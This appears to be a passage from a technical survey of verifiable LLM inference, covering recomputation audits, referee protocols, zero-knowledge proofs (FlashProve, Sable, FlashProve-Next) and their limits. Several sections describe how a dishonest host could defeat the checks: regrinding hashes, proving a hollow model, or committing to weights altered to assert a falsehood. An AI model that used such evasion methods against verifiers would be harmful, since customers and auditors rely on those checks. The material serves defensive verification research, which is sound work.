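For faster detection, the host can send a compressed hidden vector. Both sides multiply the vector by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to as few as two while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the host chose its tokens.

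Token-DiFR works on ordinary requests only if the host lets customers set the seed and uses a known sampling procedure. At temperature 0, there are no random numbers to match. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B on about 500,000 tokens each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

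### Repeating the arithmetic exactly

If the host and the checker always got identical numbers, they could simply compare hashes. Identical numbers require software that adds in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster.

Fixing the order makes generation much slower. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that it lengthened one generation step for 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut a server's total output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a batch of 11 requests slowed by 56% when one of them needed repeatable output.

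CoRun avoids much of this loss by keeping the batch size constant at 256 slots and filling the empty ones with dummy tokens. The number of active requests then doesn't affect the order in which the fast software adds numbers. The same step took 32.6 milliseconds with this method. It suits busy servers, since a server with one active request would use nearly all its computation on dummy tokens.

A checker needs to compare the scores from generating an answer token by token with those from processing the same text all at once, and these can differ even in repeatable software. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four repeatable configurations of vLLM and SGLang. On Llama 3.1 8B, three configurations gave identical scores in all 384 comparisons, and the fourth in only 3. On Gemma 3 4B, the best configuration matched in 192 comparisons and the others in 5 or fewer. A checker that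 required bit-identical scores would have rejected the honest runs that didn't match.

Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that batching and similar choices do not affect its scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models and generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, though more slowly than vLLM's normal mode. However, it runs on a single GPU, does not support mixture-of-experts models, and does not guarantee the same result on different hardware. Exact comparison is therefore practical when the host and checker have matching machines, but not yet for the whole market.

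A checker may not need identical bits if it can see the model's scores for every possible token. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) added up the differences between two sets of scores for the same three tokens. Changing the batch size produced a total difference of at most 10.9. For a small Qwen model, one step of further training produced a difference of at least 1,090, and using 8-bit weights produced a difference of at least 8,746. But returning every score would require sending more than 100,000 numbers per token.

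### Settling a dispute between two hosts

*VeriLLM* (2025) criticises TOPLOC because somebody trustworthy has to rerun the model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, reduce that party's work to a single operation. The customer gives the same job to two hosts and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the customer, finds the error as follows:

1. Each host sends hashes of its intermediate results, and the referee finds the first step at which they differ. For a language model, this could be the generation of the 212th token.
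2. The hosts send hashes for every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation at which they differ, such as one matrix multiplication.
3. If both hosts started that operation with the same inputs but report different outputs, the referee gets the inputs, repeats the operation, and rejects the host with the wrong output.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. The method always identifies the right answer if at least one host is honest. If both hosts run the same substitute model, no dispute arises.

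Verde needs identical results from honest hosts on different GPUs, so it includes software that performs additions in a fixed order. This software made Llama 3.1 8B take 98% longer to run. With two hosts doing the work, the customer pays for about four times as much computing as usual. The software also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while most hosts use 16 bits or fewer. *TAO* (2025) describes a similar procedure that accepts small rounding differences. The procedure narrows the dispute to one operation and then checks, by committee vote if necessary, whether the difference is larger than rounding could cause.

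### Who can rerun a model

These methods work best for open-weight models, because customers can download the weights or pay someone else to run the check. They would also help a developer check its hosts. Moonshot's tests measure how well a host's copy of Kimi performs, while recomputation could show whether the host is running Moonshot's weights at the promised precision.

Developers can check their own servers in the same way. One of the faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025 sometimes dropped the most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a comparable bug, in which the software picked at random between the two top-scoring candidates for 1% of tokens. Using 10,000 tokens and a version of the test that counted only the largest gaps, they perfectly separated the faulty runs from the correct ones.

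Customers of a closed model don't have the weights and often can't see the whole prompt. Even with the weights, they couldn't do the check without any hidden instructions, which change the numbers the model computes at every later position. An auditor to whom the developer gives internal access could do it, but would need the system prompt, the sampling settings and any reasoning tokens that the developer hides from customers. Customers without this access would need a cryptographic proof.

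### Checks the host cannot predict

Rerunning every answer at three to five times the speed of generation would add 20% to 33% to the total computation, so checkers will usually test a sample, and a small one can be enough. If a host swaps 10% of its answers and recomputation always exposes a swapped answer, 29 randomly chosen checks will catch the host with 95% probability. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, consider a weaker test that exposes only 1% of swapped answers and never flags an honest one. It would need about 3,000 checks for the same probability, still a small fraction of the requests at a service that handles millions a day.

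These figures assume that the host cannot tell which answers someone will check. Temperature-0 audits break this assumption, because a dishonest host could use the genuine model only for temperature-0 requests. Checks from a known account or with published questions break it too.

In Guo and colleagues' design, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer. By then the host has committed to the scores behind every token, so it can't run the genuine model afterwards and substitute its scores. The design uses proofs, so the auditor doesn't need the weights, but a checker who reruns the model also needs the host to commit before it learns of the audit. The commitments and occasional proofs reduced the server's output by about 1%.

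*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checking within a single answer. The host commits to all the intermediate values, and the checker asks for a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. The host's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. The researchers tried several ways of inventing values for a substituted model, and none passed. A few paths can still miss a deviation, so the method relies on repeated checks or penalties that make cheating unprofitable.

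The penalty must be large if checks are rare. If a host saves $0.001 by swapping an answer and the checker tests one answer in 10,000, the penalty must exceed $10 per detected swap. An anonymous reseller could refuse to pay, so the checker would need to hold a deposit or withhold payment.

Pal and colleagues hide the check inside the customer's request. The customer scatters three extra tokens through the prompt, encrypts everything, and has the host run the model on the encrypted text. The extra tokens don't affect the answer. The customer then compares the scores for those tokens with a list that a trusted party computed in advance. In a 100-token prompt, a host would have about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing the positions of all three. The customer doesn't need the weights, but computing on encrypted text is far slower than ordinary inference.

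## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets customers check a closed model's answer even though they cannot rerun the model. The host sends the proof with the answer, and anyone can use it to confirm on an ordinary computer that the host's committed weights produce that answer. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, and the customer does not have to trust the maker of the host's chips. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to create the proof, which fell sharply in 2026 but remains high.

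### What a proof establishes

The host first publishes a commitment, *C*, to its weights. It also declares an architecture, *F*, which is the model's layout: how many layers it has, how large they are and what each one calculates. When a customer sends a prompt *x* and receives an answer *y*, the proof shows that there are some weights *W* for which

Commit(*W*) = *C* and *F*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

Models usually pick tokens at random, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds a seed that fixes the random choices. The host must not choose the seed, or it could try many seeds and keep whichever answer it preferred.

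With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider still reads the prompt, as in any ordinary cloud service (*NanoZK*, 2026).

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose the host has to multiply matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host reports 51 in place of 50.

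The customer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and writes them as a column, *r*. Multiplying *B* by *r* gives (45, 61), and multiplying *A* by that gives (167, 379). Multiplying the host's matrix by *r* gives (167, 384). If the host's matrix were the correct product, the two results would match, because *A*(*Br*) = (*AB*)*r*. They differ by 5, which is the host's error of 1 times the second random number, so the check would have missed the error only if that number had been 0. If the customer draws from two billion possible values, the chance of this is one in two billion.

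Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, multiplications. The check takes 3 × 8,192², or about 200 million, roughly 2,700 times fewer.

The host has to commit to its result before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out. To avoid sending messages back and forth, proof systems usually take the random numbers from a hash of everything the host has committed to so far. Any change to the result then changes the numbers. A dishonest host could still keep making small changes until it got lucky numbers, so the chance of success has to be extremely small. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2<sup>−103</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>31</sup>, for the proof system Sable.

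So far the customer has needed *B*, which could hold the secret weights. A second random combination, a row *s*, reduces the product to one number, because *s*(*AB*)*r* = (*sA*)(*Br*). If *s* is (2, 7), then *sA* is (23, 32), and the number is 23 × 45 + 32 × 61 = 2,987. The customer now needs only *Br* instead of the weights themselves, and the host can supply it with evidence that it fits the commitment. Real systems treat the weights as values of a polynomial and check the polynomial at a random point, which works because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. Sable uses this method, starting from the answer and working backwards through the layers.

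Each combination the host reveals gives outsiders one equation about the weights, and with enough equations they could solve for the weights. Sable does not prevent this. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and intends it for open-weight models. A zero-knowledge system mixes in random values that hide the weights.

Additions and multiplications cannot directly express some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities. For these steps, the host uses a table of inputs and rounded outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Proof systems also work with remainders after division by a large prime, so different values can look the same, as 3 hours and 15 hours do on a 12-hour clock. A host could exploit this to pass off a false value as the right one. Sable prevents this by also proving limits on the intermediate values.

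### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024 the system zkLLM proved inference for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was about 200 kilobytes, according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026). A later system, zkGPT, took about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights to process each token. The only earlier proof of the same model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

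FlashProve works in two phases:

1. The host computes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. It does this once per model, and each customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte file.
2. After answering requests, the host proves them in batches. One H100 graphics processor handles a batch of 24 in a little under four minutes, reading the weights from main memory a few layers at a time. The customer receives a proof of 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest the system accepts.

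Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. A laptop could therefore check a proof, but this would take longer than reading a short answer.

One commitment lasts for about 16.5 million requests. Solberg attributes this limit to the way the commitment hides the weights, which allows at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests each. A busy service would have to publish new commitments regularly, and customers would need a way to confirm that each one covered the same weights.

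Speed depends heavily on batching. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 and 17 for a single request. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the batched rate costs about $5 per million tokens, excluding the rest of the server and its 290 gigabytes of memory.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving Maverick in the usual way on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A host that serves its customers with 100 GPUs would need at least 7,200 more to prove every answer. Proving one request in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to GPU time. As with recomputation, sampling works only if the host has to give its answer before it learns which requests it must prove.

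### Which tokens a FlashProve proof covers

Pogorelec describes a FlashProve proof as showing that a specific model generated a specific reply. Solberg, who developed a competing system, says that under the default policy a proof checks only a single token, the one that the model ranks highest after the text it has been given.

Suppose the reply is "The capital is Paris". A default proof for the text up to "is" would show that the committed model ranked "Paris" first for the next token. It would not show that the model generated "The capital is", so a cheaper model could have written those words. To cover a 300-token reply this way, the host would need 300 proofs, or about 5.6 gigabytes. The speed of 111 tokens a second counts the tokens that the model processes in a proof, but the default policy never compares most of them with the model's predictions.

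An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but does not require each one to be the model's top-ranked token. Some leeway is unavoidable because FlashProve does not check sampling, and a model running at temperature 1 often outputs its second- or third-ranked token. A looser standard would let more of a cheap model's text pass. Solberg also notes that if a host cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

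Sable's proofs cover every token of the reply, the stopping rule and the random choices. However, they are much larger and do not keep the weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights, all used for every token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
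| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Time to produce it | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times as long as running its own integer model |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines, so they do not show which system is faster. Sable took 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor.

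### What the Lean proofs guarantee

An error in a proof system can go unnoticed for a long time, because false proofs look just like true ones. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's team wanted a safeguard because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. So the team wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

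These proofs establish completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that an honest host can always convince a customer, and soundness means that a dishonest host has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. The team also wrote a checking program in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This program is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++, which gave the same results as the Lean program on every test proof.

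The Lean proofs apply to a mathematical description of the protocol. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that this description, the technical paper and the running code match, and somebody has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the right guarantees. The program that produces the zero-knowledge proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in that program could not make a correct checking program accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights or cause proofs of true statements to fail.

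Anthropic presents the work as "intermediate progress". It released FlashProve as a research prototype and tested it on Meta's model, not on Claude.

### The proved model and the served model

Hosts run models in floating-point arithmetic, where results depend on the order of additions. A proof needs one exact result, so zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable use an integer version of the model. FlashProve started from a 4-bit copy of Maverick released by a third party and replaced the harder steps with lookup tables.

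The integer version is a slightly different model. On two sets of text, FlashProve's first choice of token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions, Solberg reports. If a host wrote a 200-token reply with the 16-bit model at temperature 0 and the integer model disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, the two would match throughout with probability

0.932<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.0000008,

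or less than one in a million. An honest host could almost never prove such a reply token by token.

One solution is to serve the integer model itself, as Sable requires. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's first choice matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Many of the mismatches are probably harmless, since a sentence can often continue in several equally good ways. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve ran no such benchmarks.

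Hosts would still have to replace their serving software, and customers would get a model that its developer may never have evaluated. Safety test results for the 16-bit model would not automatically apply to this one.

Song raises a further objection to proving an integer model while serving a floating-point one. The host may sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and whether this happens depends on calculations that are supposed to stay secret. Anyone who sends enough requests and records which ones fail can therefore learn something about the hidden values.

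### Spot-checking the native computation

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, leaves the serving software unchanged. Song is an independent researcher, and the project did not come from Anthropic's team, despite its name. While the model runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. The provider then commits to the whole record, and a hash of that commitment selects random blocks and generated tokens to check. Blocks that require more computation are more likely to be selected.

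To check a block, the proof recomputes it from the recorded inputs and allows only for the rounding in that block. If rounding can shift each block's output by up to 0.001, for example, the check has to tolerate only that much. A check of the final answer would have to tolerate the accumulated shift, which could reach 0.06 or more across 60 blocks. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows fell outside the permitted range.

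If at least a share *s* of the work is bad, one random sample misses it with probability at most 1 − *s*, and *k* samples all miss it with probability at most

(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Ten samples all miss the bad work about 0.1% of the time if half of the work is bad, and 35% of the time if a tenth is.

The provider chooses when to commit, so it can make trivial changes to its record and try again until the hash selects only good blocks. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be at most 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion. With *s* = 0.5, this takes 105 samples, because

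2<sup>64</sup> × 0.5<sup>105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>.

The design draws three separate groups of samples, so it needs 315 in total. Stricter thresholds need more.

| Share of bad work that the proof rules out | Samples in each group | Total samples | Approximate cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times the default |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
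| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song acknowledges that at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still have its proofs accepted. This is the limit of the guarantee, and any single attempt is less likely to succeed than it suggests. If 10% of the provider's work were bad, 105 samples would all miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider that can retry with little effort could make that many attempts.

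Song chose the default because the most common ways of saving money affect much more than half of the work. When a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every block is wrong. Quantizing all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the work bad by a simple count, and all of it when the count included later blocks that use a bad result. Mixing two models within one reply would stay below the threshold, but the provider would have to keep both models in memory and would save less than half the cost.

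This argument is reasonable for a host that wants to save money, but weaker for other threats. An attacker who wants to change one sentence in a reply needs to replace only a few tokens, and Song explicitly excludes such small edits. The design also excludes cheating methods built to fool its own checks. By Song's estimate, one such method could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while the proof system counted only about 4% as bad. Song considers it exotic because real services have no other use for it, but someone determined to cheat would still have a reason to build it.

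FlashProve-Next proves a broader statement than FlashProve does. The statement covers hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and the sampling rule, and it ties each proof to a fresh number from the customer. It does not cover log probabilities, sampling settings that the customer chooses, or text that a second model adds, such as a summary of the reasoning.

Most measurements so far come from small models. A proof for a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model took 450 seconds of GPU time, in a mode that needs only 153 samples because the random numbers come from outside. One check on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model took 1.5 seconds to prove, but the weights were public. Song has not yet proved that the fastest version of the system keeps everything secret.

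### A valid proof from a hollow model

Even a perfect proof covers only the weights that the host committed to. Gong and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call Hollow-LLM. A dishonest host declares a large architecture, fills it with a small model, and sets the remaining weights so that they contribute nothing. It then commits to all the weights.

In a typical language model, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose result is always zero passes its input on unchanged. Suppose a host advertises a 60-layer model in which 40 layers do nothing, and runs only the other 20 to answer prompts. This saves about two-thirds of the work. The host can still prove that the 60-layer model gives the answer it returned, because the skipped layers would not have changed that answer.

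Gong and colleagues stress that the mathematics of the proofs is sound. But the proofs establish only that the output is correct for the committed weights, not that the weights make use of the declared size, which customers also care about. Customers can easily misunderstand this. The glossary of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, describes the certificate from such a proof as containing details like the model's size, which could lead a reader to think that a large model produced the output.

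Few outsiders know the architecture of a leading closed model, so a reseller could commit to a cheap model's weights, call the model Claude Opus and attach a valid proof to every answer. Like an attested hash, the proofs would show that the weights had not changed, but not that they belonged to Claude Opus.

Testing the hollow model's behaviour might expose it, since it is only as capable as the small model inside. But two hollow models with different declared sizes could give exactly the same answers, so a test of ability cannot measure size, though ability matters more to most customers.

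### Tying a commitment to an evaluated model

The attack works only if nobody outside the company knows which weights the commitment should represent, so Gong and colleagues exclude public weights from it. With an open-weight model, customers can compute the right commitment themselves. In Sable, a program converts the developer's published file to the integer version in the same way every time, and the commitment is a hash that anyone can recompute from the result and compare with the host's.

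The developer of a closed model could sign a commitment to the model's weights and publish it in a registry. A relay claiming to sell Claude would then have to supply proofs that matched Anthropic's commitment, which it could get only by sending the requests to Anthropic, unless somebody had stolen the weights. The developer could still publish a commitment to a weaker model than the one it gave evaluators.

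An evaluator can close that gap by requiring proofs during the evaluation. It sends its test questions, checks that every answer comes with a valid proof under one commitment, and publishes the score with that commitment. Customers then check that their own answers come with proofs under the same commitment. A hollow model would receive a low score, and a provider would gain nothing by recognising the test questions and sending them to a better model, because it would have to use that model for customers too.

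This is already affordable for some tests. At FlashProve's speed and the same assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 2.6 hours and cost about $5. The default policy suits such a test because each answer is a single letter. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are harder because the evaluator has to read whole replies, and tests of programming agents usually need far more than 1,024 tokens. The score would also apply only to the integer model, so the provider would have to serve that version to customers.

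An evaluator with access to the weights could instead test the model on its own machine, using any method, and then compute the commitment there. The developer would not have to prove the test answers, but it would have to let the weights leave its control or give the evaluator access to its servers.

Neither arrangement reveals faults that the evaluation missed. Huynh and Hardouin, for example, altered a model's weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon. If a host then committed to those weights, it could produce a valid proof that its model gave that answer.
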